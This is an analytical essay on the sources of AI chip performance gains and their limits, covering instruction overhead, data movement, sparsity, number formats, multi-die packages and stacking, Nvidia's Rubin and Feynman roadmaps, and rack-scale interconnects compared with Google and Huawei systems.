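Dally's own percentages for the first two rows are 2,000 and 500 because he divides the overhead by the arithmetic energy there. His 22 and 16 percent for the matrix instructions only make sense as shares of total energy. If every row is measured the same way, energy per operation fell by a factor of about 14 between the first row and the third. That is close to the factor of 12.5 he credits to complex instructions in his breakdown of Nvidia's gains.

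In the GPUs that Nvidia now ships, the overhead is about 11 percent. Removing it completely would improve energy efficiency by

1 / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 1.12

so this source of growth is nearly exhausted. Most of the gain came with the first tensor cores in 2017. Going from 21 to 11 percent since then has saved only about a ninth of the energy.

Keeping number formats at a fixed width has a small advantage. Instruction overhead doesn't depend on the width of the numbers, so it becomes a larger share of the total whenever the arithmetic takes fewer resources. The moderator at the lecture described this as a growing problem at four bits and below. Nvidia has had to keep enlarging its instructions to offset it, and would no longer need to if the width stayed fixed.

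### Moving data over shorter distances

Most of the remaining wasted energy goes into sending signals along wires. Reading a 32-bit number from a large memory spread over the whole die takes about 50 picojoules, again at 45 nanometres, which is ten times as much as reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit. Carrying the address to the large memory and the data back takes 45 of those 50 picojoules, while the memory cell itself uses almost nothing.

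Programmers and designers can reduce this by reordering a computation so that the chip uses each number in more calculations before fetching another, a technique called tiling. In a series of designs called Magnet, Nvidia's researchers improved the energy efficiency of an image-recognition network by 43 percent with better orderings. Circuit designers can also reduce the energy each signal uses by making the voltage on the wire change by less. Dally's 2022 slides give a fourfold saving for such a circuit.

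Neither technique affects the arithmetic, which used the bulk of the energy in the research accelerator that Dally showed. If wires and memories took 40 percent of a chip's energy and designers cut that to a quarter, the chip would use

0.6 + 0.4 / 4 = 0.7

times as much energy, and could do 1.4 times as much work per watt.

An Nvidia research chip gives some idea of how much more efficient a die could become. Built on a 5-nanometre process, it reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt with four-bit inputs, half of which were zeros, The Next Platform reported. Dally's figures imply roughly 16 trillion for the B200, also in FP4 and counting skipped operations. But the research chip had an area of only 0.153 square millimetres, thousands of times smaller than a GPU die, so its data never had to travel far. Its clock could also run as slowly as 152 MHz, which allows a low voltage,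 but a GPU running that slowly would need many more dies to do the same work. The sixfold difference is therefore an optimistic upper limit for a full-sized chip.

### Sparsity

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and in 2015 Dally and his co-authors found that most connections could be removed without any loss of accuracy. A chip can skip the multiplication when a weight is zero, but the zeros fall in random places, and arithmetic units work fastest when numbers arrive in a regular order.

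Dally spent the next four or five years looking for a way around this. One of his group's attempts, a chip called SCNN, multiplied all the non-zero weights by all the non-zero activations and then sorted out where each product belonged. It did the sorting at the output, where the numbers are wider and take more energy to move, and Dally now calls this "exactly the wrong thing to do". In his slides, he calls it "surprisingly difficult" to actually save energy through sparsity, because the overhead of irregularity easily cancels out the savings in arithmetic.

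Forcing the zeros into a pattern worked. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have supported 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are non-zero. A developer takes a trained network, sets the two smallest weights in each group to zero, and trains it further so that the remaining weights can adjust. The software then stores only the non-zero weights and a short record of their positions.

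Suppose a group of weights is 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.6, and the activations to multiply them by are 2, 5, 1 and 3. The full calculation is

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.4

Pruning keeps 0.8 and −0.6 and records that they were in the first and fourth positions. The chip uses that record to pick the first and fourth activations and calculates

0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2

Structured sparsity removes two of every four weights, and further training has to make up for the resulting differences in output. The hardware then does two multiplications instead of four, and it stays regular because every group keeps exactly two weights. Chipmakers still count all four multiplications, which doubles the advertised peak without increasing the arithmetic done per second.

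Delivered speed usually rises by less. The developer prunes a network that has already gone through training, so the method as Dally described it does nothing for the original training run. In decode, where reading the weights takes most of the time, the gain depends on how much smaller they become. Recording two positions out of four takes two bits each, so a group of four weights needs

2 × 16 + 4 = 36 bits instead of 64 in a 16-bit format

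2 × 4 + 4 = 12 bits instead of 16 in FP4, ignoring scale factors

Sparsity speeds up reading the weights by at most 1.8 times in 16 bits but only 1.3 times in FP4, because the record of the nonzero weights' positions doesn't shrink with the format. A sparse FP4 weight takes up three bits on average, no better than a dense three-bit format, and *ParetoQ* found that three-bit models already work well. The sparsity pattern also requires the chip to supply four activations for every two multiplications, and the data paths for operands were already a bottleneck in narrow formats.

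Skipping operations no longer seems to double performance on Nvidia's newest chips. Even if it explains the whole gap between Rubin's training and inference figures, the gain is only a factor of 1.4.

### Could sparsity replace another halving?

Greater sparsity could still raise headline performance. In his slides, Dally suggests reducing the density of non-zero weights to 25 or even 10 percent, and skipping zeros among the activations as well. Keeping one non-zero weight in four would double the advertised peak again. Zeros among the activations are harder to skip because they change with every input, so no one can arrange them in advance.

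Sparsity's contribution to useful performance is best judged against a smaller dense model. A network with 20 billion weights, half of them zero, needs as many multiplications as a dense network with 10 billion. Sparsity is worth a full doubling only if the sparse network performs as well as a dense one with 20 billion weights, and it provides no gain if the sparse network performs no better than the dense one with 10 billion.

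The multipliers that Frantar and colleagues found for narrower formats offer a comparison for sparsity. When weights and activations go from eight bits to four, each parameter is 0.747 / 0.857, or 87 percent, as effective as before. To match the gain from that step, the half-empty network would have to perform as well as a dense one with about 17 billion weights. Going from four bits to two leaves each parameter only 39 percent as effective, so a two-bit network of 20 billion parameters would perform like a four-bit one of about 8 billion. That is fewer than the 10 billion a developer could run at the same speed in FP4. The half-empty network should at least come close to the dense one with 10 billion weights, so sparsity looks more promising than two-bit arithmetic.

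Sparsity has also disappointed people for longer. GPUs have had 2:4 sparsity since 2020, but Nvidia still quoted the speed advantage of its 2025 and 2026 four-bit training recipes in dense operations. A forecast that counts sparsity as a future doubling would need evidence that developers of large models are using it.

### Logarithmic numbers

A format can also improve without getting narrower, if its values sit in better places. Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next. With two mantissa bits there are four steps:

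| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2 |

A logarithmic number consists of a sign and an exponent, with no mantissa. The exponent has fractional bits, so with two of them it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on. Each positive number in the format is then 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19 times the one before.

The worst rounding error occurs halfway between two adjacent values. For floating point, that point is 1.125, which is 12.5 percent above 1. For logarithmic numbers, it is about 9.5 percent above the lower value, wherever the number lies. Dally quotes these figures as 13 and 9 percent. The worst error for four-bit integers is much larger, at 33 percent, because 1.5 has to round to 1 or 2.

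An extra mantissa bit halves the error, so reducing it by a factor of 12.5 / 9.5 ≈ 1.3 is worth about 0.4 bits. The logarithmic format's advantage is even smaller at four bits. FP4 has one mantissa bit, which gives it two steps per power of two. By the same calculation, its worst error for normal values is 25 percent, against 21 percent for a logarithmic format with two steps.

Multiplying logarithmic numbers is easy, since it only requires adding the exponents, as on a slide rule:

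2^1.25 × 2^0.5 = 2^1.75

Addition is the problem because there is no simple rule for the exponent of a sum such as 2^1.25 + 2^0.5. The chip has to convert both numbers to ordinary ones, add them and convert the result back. A network needs one addition for every multiplication, so this extra work would outweigh the savings from simpler multiplication.

Dally's solution is to postpone most of the conversion. Suppose four products are 2^1.25, 2^0.5, 2^2.25 and 2^3.5. The chip sorts them by the fractional part of the exponent. The whole part is just a shift in binary, so it can add up 2¹ + 2² = 6 for the numbers ending in .25 and 2⁰ + 2³ = 9 for those ending in .5. At the end it multiplies each subtotal by a constant:

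6 × 2^0.25 + 9 × 2^0.5 ≈ 7.1 + 12.7 = 19.9

Even when the chip adds up thousands of products, it does only one such multiplication for each possible fraction, so the overhead per product is negligible. But it has to keep several running totals instead of one and send each product to the correct total.

Dally said logarithmic numbers have not caught on because floating point is almost as good and people know it. There is even less to gain over FP4, because its multiplier handles only two-bit mantissas and is already tiny. Logarithmic numbers could make four-bit models slightly more accurate and might help developers move some sensitive layers from eight bits to four, but they can't substitute for halving the number of bits again.

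The same is true of lookup tables. A four-bit code can stand for any 16 values, which can be set during training to suit the network best. According to Dally's slides, this makes the arithmetic inefficient, because the chip has to convert each code to an ordinary number before multiplying, so lookup tables are mainly a way to store weights.

### The pace this allows

Better process technology and lower instruction overhead could together multiply the performance of a die by about 2 to 3 between 2022 and 2029. Dense 16-bit performance per die has doubled every 2.4 years since the V100, and at that rate it would multiply by 7.5 over the same period. Sparsity might close part of the gap for some users. Shifting more silicon to FP4 might also help, though Blackwell Ultra has already made most of that shift.

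The slowdown may have begun. The B200 is 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in dense 16-bit arithmetic, but it has two dies, so each die is only 11 to 26 percent faster than the H100's single die. The two chips use closely related manufacturing processes, so two years of design work added about 5 to 12 percent a year to 16-bit throughput per die. This slightly understates what Blackwell's designers achieved, because they were also making room for FP4.

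### Physical limits and older forecasts

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when shrinking transistors would stop making GPUs faster. They collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and tested 21 features that might explain peak performance. Two of them, process size and number of cores, were enough to predict it well. They extended the past trends in both features until each reached a limit.

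They put the hard limit on process size at 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, with most of the probability below 3 nanometres. Once process size reaches its limit, the number of cores can keep growing if each core uses fewer transistors. The smallest count in their data was 600,000 transistors per core, and about 2.4 million for GPUs used in machine learning, so they assumed a limit in that region. They then drew limits and growth rates at random 1,000 times and ran the model with each set.

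In the model's median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and cores in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FP32 operations per second outside the tensor cores. The model leaves out stacked chips and does not treat heat as a separate limit. It also assumes that progress continues at its past pace until it reaches the limit.

Chips released since then have not followed the trend towards that level. The B200, at 62 trillion, is slightly slower than the H100 despite its second die. Performance has flattened before 2027 and below the predicted range because Nvidia chose to devote its silicon to tensor cores, which the forecast excluded, and not for the reason given in the model. The forecast is therefore of little use for predicting AI performance, and treating its numbers as a ceiling would be misleading.

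The model also uses process names to measure transistor size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend this by showing that the two have moved together, but the names have fallen much faster than the spacing between wires. If the names of Nvidia's processes keep shrinking at the rate they did from 2012 to 2024, when they fell from 28 nanometres to 4, they will reach 0.7 in about 2035. Gates and wires could still be tens of nanometres apart by then.

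The accuracy of other forecasts also depends on how performance gains are measured. Epoch AI cites an Intel projection from 2022 that chips would do 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2030. Nvidia's H100 reached almost exactly this rate in 16-bit tensor arithmetic in 2022, but the B200 is still 16 times slower than the projected rate in ordinary FP32. Dally's slides from 2022 predicted a further factor of 2 to 2.5 from process technology after 16 nanometres. N5 had already exceeded that according to TSMC's stated power savings, but the prediction still looks reasonable by Dally's later accounting, in which the entire move from 28 to 4 nanometres yielded a factor of 3.

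The forecast that has held up best is a more modest one from the industry's 2022 roadmap, which Epoch AI also cites. The roadmap predicted that basic dimensions would shrink more slowly and level off around 2028. TSMC's plan for a 6 percent area saving in 2029 fits that well.

Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac that physics would allow transistor density to increase another 20 to 100 times, depending on how well manufacturers can stack layers of transistors. TSMC's roadmap increases density by a factor of 1.8 in seven years. At that pace, even a 20-fold increase would take about 36 years.

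## How much do larger packages add?

Designers can also give each chip more silicon. Nvidia could hardly make a single die any larger, so it built Blackwell with two, which accounts for the factor of 2 for die area in Dally's breakdown.

### The reticle limit

A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate, the reticle, and projecting a reduced image onto the silicon wafer. It prints one rectangle, moves the wafer and prints the next. Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package* gives the largest rectangle that current machines can print:

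26 mm × 33 mm = 858 mm²

The A100, at 826 square millimetres, and the H100, at 814, had already come close to this limit.

Two dies also waste less silicon than one die of twice the size would. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of 8-square-centimetre dies would be perfect, but only 20 percent of dies twice as large. The maker can test the smaller dies first and join only good ones. (Makers also rescue many flawed dies by switching off the damaged blocks.)

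Nvidia had put two GPUs on one board before Blackwell, in products such as the K80. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a fairly slow switch connected those dies, whereas a purpose-built link connects Blackwell's. That link carries 10 terabytes per second, over five times the 1.8 that Dally gives for the links leaving the package, so software can treat the two dies as one GPU.

### Joining dies side by side

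The wires on an ordinary circuit board are too coarse for such a link. Makers instead mount the dies and their memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, which sits on a coarser base called the substrate. In CoWoS-L, the TSMC technique that Nvidia uses, most of the interposer is made of a material cheaper than silicon, with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies meet.

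Every added part is another chance to ruin the package. Blackwell has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and a package of twice the size would have four and sixteen. If each part attaches successfully 99 percent of the time, the share of working packages is

0.99^10 ≈ 90% for ten parts

0.99^20 ≈ 82% for twenty parts

and one bad joint can write off all the good silicon around it. Large packages also warp because their materials expand by different amounts as they heat up. Hardwareluxx explains that a deformation of a few micrometres can be enough to break the contact between some of the dies and the substrate. Glass substrates might stay flatter, and researchers are working on them, but they are still years from wide use.

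### What happened to Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap showed four compute dies in Rubin Ultra, Rubin's 2027 successor, and stacked dies in Feynman, planned for 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia has probably dropped the four-die design since then. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relays a SemiAnalysis claim that Nvidia switched to a two-die version because of manufacturing concerns. *Narazily AI ambice Nvidie na realitu?*, a Czech report published by Cnews.cz in July, adds that Taiwanese sources had reported the same problem in March and that Nvidia's June roadmap no longer showed four dies.

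Nvidia has not confirmed the change. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the "road map is intact" (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*), but was responding to a separate story about a delayed rack. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the roadmap was "on track" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)). Neither statement mentions the number of dies.

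An earlier rumour on the hardware site Wccftech described the likely substitute, two packages of two dies each on the same board. The board would have as much silicon and memory as before, so a forecast of performance per board would still hold, but one per package would be too high by a factor of two. The substitute may still be somewhat slower because, according to Cnews.cz, signals between the two packages have to cross the circuit board, which probably slows them and uses more energy.

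Four dies in one package may simply arrive later. In November Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing due in 2028, with more than 50,000 CUDA cores (Nvidia's name for the ordinary arithmetic units outside the tensor cores). Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, or 14,336 on each, so the new chip would need

50,000 / 14,336 ≈ 3.5

dies of the same kind, which means four with some units switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) also suspects a four-die layout, though Nvidia hasn't disclosed one. AMD plans four dies for its MI500, expected in the second half of 2027, according to Wccftech. If AMD ships it on time, the trouble with Rubin Ultra was probably specific to Nvidia's design.

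### Stacking dies

Stacking puts more silicon in a package without making it wider. Hybrid bonding is the densest way to connect two stacked dies. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, with small copper pads set into glass-like insulation, and presses them together. The insulation sticks on contact, and heating then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. Without solder, the pads can be about 9 micrometres apart instead of 40, so the same area fits (40/9)² ≈ 20 times as many connections.

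Heat is harder to deal with. Coolers usually sit on top of the package, so heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one. A Blackwell package that draws 1,200 watts, including power for memory, over about 1,600 square millimetres of compute silicon produces roughly 0.75 watts per square millimetre. Two such layers would produce 1.5 watts per square millimetre. If the cooling can't remove more heat than before, each layer can use only half the power.

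How much performance that costs depends on the voltage. Switching power is proportional to V² × f, so if designers can lower the voltage in step with the frequency, power falls with the cube of the frequency. Half the power then allows a frequency of

0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79

and the two layers together do 2 × 0.79 ≈ 1.6 times the work of one. If the voltage is already as low as it can go, the frequency has to halve too, and the second layer adds nothing. With unchanged cooling, stacking two compute dies is therefore worth between 1 and 1.6 times, well short of the doubling that the extra silicon suggests.

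Feynman may not stack compute dies at all. 大原 (Ohara, 2026), in a Japanese column on Nvidia's 2028 roadmap, points out that the company has revealed nothing about the design beyond the words "die stacking" and "custom HBM", a special version of its memory stacks. He connects it with a paper Nvidia published in 2021, which proposed building GPUs from interchangeable modules so that AI chips could have a different mix from scientific ones. The paper predicted that limited memory bandwidth would account for 28 to 30 percent of the running time of deep learning programs. A stacked layer of fast memory that removed the whole delay would speed those programs up by

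1 / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 1.4

without raising peak performance. Memory also runs cooler than arithmetic units, so such a stack would be easier to build. A forecast that counts Feynman's second layer as a doubling of peak performance has no announcement to rest on.

### Per package, per area, per watt, per dollar

The second die doubles performance per package but leaves performance per square millimetre unchanged. The table compares the dense 16-bit performance of Nvidia's recent chips, in trillions of operations per second.

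| Chip | Year | Compute dies | Per package | Per mm² | Per watt | Per dollar at trend prices (A100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 312 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 990 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 2,500 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2 | 2,500 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.7–2.2 | 3.8 |

Some inputs are approximate. The area column assumes 800 square millimetres for each die from the B200 onwards, which is Cnews.cz's estimate for Rubin. The power ratings are 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100, and 1,200 and 1,400 for the faster versions of the B200 and B300. Wccftech reports 1,800- and 2,300-watt versions of Rubin. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices, so the last column assumes that prices rise 22.7 percent a year from the A100 onwards, the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best GPU of each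 year. Because that column uses a trend instead of actual prices, it can't show whether a particular chip was good value.

From the A100 to the B200, performance rose 8-fold per package, but only 4.1-fold per square millimetre, 3.5-fold per dollar and 2.7-fold per watt. The B300 draws more power than the B200 but is no faster in this format, because Nvidia focused its improvements on FP4.

Rubin's result depends heavily on the format. It has the same number of dies as Blackwell, so none of its gain over the B200 comes from a larger package:

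| Gain from B200 to Rubin | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Per package | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Per mm² | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Per watt | 0.8–1.1 | 1.8–2.3 |
| Per dollar at trend prices | 1.1 | 2.3 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is hardly more efficient than a chip two years older. The 8-bit gain is much larger than a finer process could explain, and part of it seems to come from a change in how Nvidia divides the silicon. 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit on Blackwell and 4.4 times as fast on Rubin. Nvidia can repeat that change only while it has 16-bit capacity left to give up.

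The 64-bit figures in Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) show how large such a shift can be. The B200 does 37 trillion 64-bit operations per second and the B300 only 1.25 trillion, though both packages have the same number of dies. Rubin does 33 trillion, and can reach 200 trillion in matrix arithmetic by emulating 64-bit precision on its tensor cores.

### Growth that customers paid for

During the best years of clock scaling, buyers got faster processors without paying much more for them or for electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that GPU improvements have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. By their figures, the B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top server and workstation processors of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

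For the best GPU of each year, they found that 16-bit performance grew 68.7 percent a year, the price 22.7 percent and the power rating 8.6 percent. Dividing the growth factors gives the improvement for a fixed budget of money or power:

1.687 / 1.227 ≈ 1.37, or 37 percent a year per dollar

1.687 / 1.086 ≈ 1.55, or 55 percent a year per watt

Performance per GPU doubles every 1.3 years, compared with 2.2 years for performance per dollar and 1.6 years for performance per watt. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices account for 39 percent of the growth per GPU and higher power for 16 percent. Adding these shares would count some of the growth twice, because a package with more silicon both costs more and draws more power.

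These trends cover a long period, and power has risen much faster lately. From the A100's 400 watts to the B300's 1,400, it grew

(1,400 / 400)^(1/5) ≈ 1.28

or 28 percent a year, more than three times the long-run rate. Across Nvidia's whole data-centre range, prices took 5 years to double and power 15, so buyers of the fastest chips have paid for more of their growth than other customers.

### Cooling, power and packaging capacity

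Rubin uses 1,800 to 2,300 watts, compared with Blackwell's 1,200, on about the same area of compute silicon. According to an unconfirmed report by Wccftech, Nvidia had trouble with the mix of indium and graphite that carries heat from the dies to the cooler, and planned to go back to ordinary graphite. *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compares two designs for Rubin Ultra, one that pumps coolant through channels 0.1 millimetres wide and one that uses a vapour chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which liquid evaporates over the hot spots and condenses where it is cooler.

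Getting the power in is a problem too, because chips run at less than 1 volt and so need enormous currents. If all of it arrived at 0.8 volts, the A100 would need 500 amperes and the larger version of Rubin

2,300 / 0.8 ≈ 2,900 amperes

The power lost as heat in a wire rises with the square of the current. Nearly six times the current through the same wiring would waste about 33 times as much power, so designers have to use thicker conductors and move the voltage converters closer to the dies.

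Packaging plants also limit how many large packages Nvidia can sell. A package with twice the area needs at least twice the interposer area, so a plant that processes a fixed number of wafers makes at most half as many packages. Hardwareluxx mentions switching from round wafers to rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges, but doubts that panels will be ready for mass production in 2027.

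Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments, the clearest public sign of how tight supplies are, rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in summer and $390 billion by late October. Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multiyear memory contracts, so packaging may no longer be the tightest constraint. Packaging is also cheaper to expand than chip production. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that Intel would invest in both, but that a chip factory costs much more than a packaging plant. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a rumour that Intel will package Feynman, though its main source is an anonymous X account.

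More packaging capacity would not by itself add much computing power. Four dies do about the same amount of arithmetic in one package as in two, apart from savings on communication, and they use the same share of the world's advanced wafer supply.

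## How much do rack-scale systems add?

Fast links matter between packages as well as between dies, because the largest models no longer fit on one GPU. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said the computation needed to train a leading model had grown about 10-million-fold since 2012. Single GPUs became 5,000 times faster, and the remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many of them in parallel.

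Nvidia now designs whole racks of GPUs and quotes performance per rack as well as per chip. In a technical post on its Rubin generation, Nvidia describes the data centre, "not a single GPU server, as the unit of compute". Adding chips to a rack raises its peak performance, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon. Faster links between chips don't change the peak, but they let each chip do more useful work because it spends less time waiting for the others.

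### Splitting a model across chips

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, keeps a full copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and exchanges corrections to the weights after every batch. When the model is too large for one GPU, developers also have to split the model itself:

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
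|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every matrix | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations, where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Activations, on the way to the chosen experts and back |

With tensor parallelism over four GPUs, each GPU does a quarter of a layer's multiplications, but none can start the next layer until they have combined their partial results. Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic, but some stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. If 24 small batches pass through eight stages, each stage is idle for 7 of the 31 steps, or 23 percent.

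Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes the two exchanges it needs in every layer that has experts. Each GPU first sends its tokens' activations to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts (dispatch), and those GPUs then send the results back (combine). Any GPU may need to send data to any other, and the next layer cannot start until the results arrive.

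Operators accept this traffic because spreading the experts over more GPUs leaves each GPU with fewer weights to read from memory for every token it produces. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) lists wide expert parallelism among the main techniques that leading laboratories use to serve models. Another is to process prompts and generate output on separate groups of GPUs, so that long prompts don't delay users waiting for their next token.

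### Communication time and computing time

NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction on Blackwell. The ordinary network between servers carries 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, one-eighteenth as much, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*.

Suppose that each GPU generates output for 125 users at once. In every layer, a token's activations consist of 8,000 numbers, which go to eight experts at one byte per number and come back at two bytes per number. Each GPU then has to send

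125 × 8 × 8,000 × (1 + 2) bytes = 24 megabytes

per layer. Suppose also that its own work on a layer takes 30 microseconds, and that the model has 60 layers.

| | NVLink | Network between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Communication per layer | 27 µs | 480 µs |
| Computing per layer | 30 µs | 30 µs |
| Share of the time the GPU works | 53% | 6% |
| Time per token, 60 layers | 3.4 ms | 31 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 290 | 33 |

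Software can hide part of the delay by computing on one half of the tokens while the other half is in transit. That could hide most of the 27 microseconds but no more than 30 of the 480. The figures in the right-hand column are slightly too pessimistic, because a quarter of the traffic would stay inside a server with 32 GPUs in four servers. In practice, operators avoid the slow network by keeping all the experts within one server, which gives each GPU more weights to read.

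Narrower formats used to reduce this traffic as they sped up the arithmetic. If activations stay at four bits or more, links have to speed up as much as the chips do to keep the same bandwidth per operation, and Rubin's don't. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia lowered Rubin's NVLink figure from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The lower figure is 1.7 times Blackwell's, while dense FP4 performance rises 3.5 times, so each operation has less than half the link bandwidth it had on Blackwell.

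The network between racks is improving faster. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes, per second for each Rubin GPU. If that is the rate in each direction, NVLink's bandwidth advantage shrinks from 18-fold to 7.5-fold, so a GPU loses less by being outside the rack.

### Nvidia's racks and their names

Nvidia's standard server joins eight GPUs with NVLink. The NVL72, which arrived with Blackwell, joins 72 the same way in one rack. Rubin uses the same rack design, called Oberon. Oberon's planned successor, Kyber, holds 144 GPUs on 36 upright circuit boards, with four GPUs on each.

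Kyber's size follows from its switches. Each GPU has 72 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and the rack has 72 switch chips with 144 lanes each:

144 GPUs × 72 lanes = 72 switches × 144 lanes = 10,368 lanes

Every GPU can therefore connect to every switch, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. A larger group needs switches with more lanes or a second layer of switches.

| System | Timing | Racks | GPU packages | Compute dies |
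|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server | In use | – | 8 | 16 |
| GB200 NVL72 | In use | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Shipping since 2026 | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | Planned for 2027 | 1 | 144 | 576 or 288 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2027 or 2028, small numbers | 8 | 576 | 2,304 or 1,152 |
| Feynman NVL1152 (Kyber) | Planned for 2028 | 8 | 1,152 | Not disclosed |

The lower die counts apply if Nvidia has indeed dropped the four-die package for Rubin Ultra.

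Nvidia's rack names are easy to misread because the company has switched between counting dies and counting packages. It first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, after its 144 dies, and then, as Nvidia notes on its blog, renamed it the NVL72, after its 72 packages. "NVL144" now means a Kyber rack with 144 packages. "NVL576" used to mean a single Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains, but it now means eight Oberon racks with 576 packages in total. Anyone who applies an old NVL576 forecast to the new system will expect a quarter of the packages it will have.

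Per-rack performance figures need similar care. In its report on the March 2026 roadmap, Tom's Hardware put a Kyber rack at no less than four times the performance of a Blackwell NVL72. The number of dies alone would give 576 / 144 = 4. If each die also matched Rubin's dense FP4 rate, the gain would be

2 (packages) × 2 (dies per package) × 3.5 (speed per die) = 14

Only the first factor comes from the rack, and it reflects the extra GPUs. The calculation doesn't depend on the links between them. Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* describes a system of 16 ordinary racks that already has 1,152 GPUs, as many as the NVL1152 will have. In the NVL1152, Nvidia plans to add NVLink between the racks.

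### Google's pods and Huawei's CloudMatrix

Google has linked its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in larger groups for years. A pod of TPU v4, which Google began using in 2020, has 4,096 chips, and a pod of Ironwood, announced in 2025, has up to 9,216. Each chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up, and optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips. This layout needs fewer switches than Nvidia's, but data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips, which is a disadvantage for expert parallelism.

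Google rates a full Ironwood pod at 42.5 exaFLOPS (thousands of petaFLOPS) in FP8. That is about 118 times the dense peak of a Blackwell NVL72, but the pod has 128 times as many chips, so the difference mostly reflects how many chips Google links together rather than how well each one performs.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its 384 Ascend 910C processors each do about 0.78 petaFLOPS in dense 16-bit arithmetic, less than a third of a Blackwell GPU's 2.5. Together they reach 300 petaFLOPS, compared with 180 for an NVL72. The system fills 16 racks and uses thousands of optical links. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about four times as much power as an NVL72, or 2.4 times as much per operation. Linking many chips can thus close a gap in system performance, though not in efficiency, if the buyer has enough electricity.

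### What linking alone gains

The cleanest comparison comes from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for running language models. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) compares Blackwell GPUs in an NVL72 rack with Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers. Both systems ran the same mixture-of-experts model in FP4 with the same software and kept prompt processing separate from output. The rack could spread the experts over up to 32 GPUs, and the servers over eight. At 125 tokens per second for each user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as the servers.

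The chips were not quite identical. The version in the rack has a peak about 11 percent higher (10 petaFLOPS in dense FP4 against 9), so the links account for a factor of roughly

4.4 / 1.11 ≈ 4.0

The cost per token fell by a slightly smaller factor, 3.87, which implies that a GPU in the rack costs about 14 percent more per hour. These figures come from the best points on the curves. SemiAnalysis recommends the rack for speeds between 75 and 200 tokens per second per user, where spreading the experts widely helps most.

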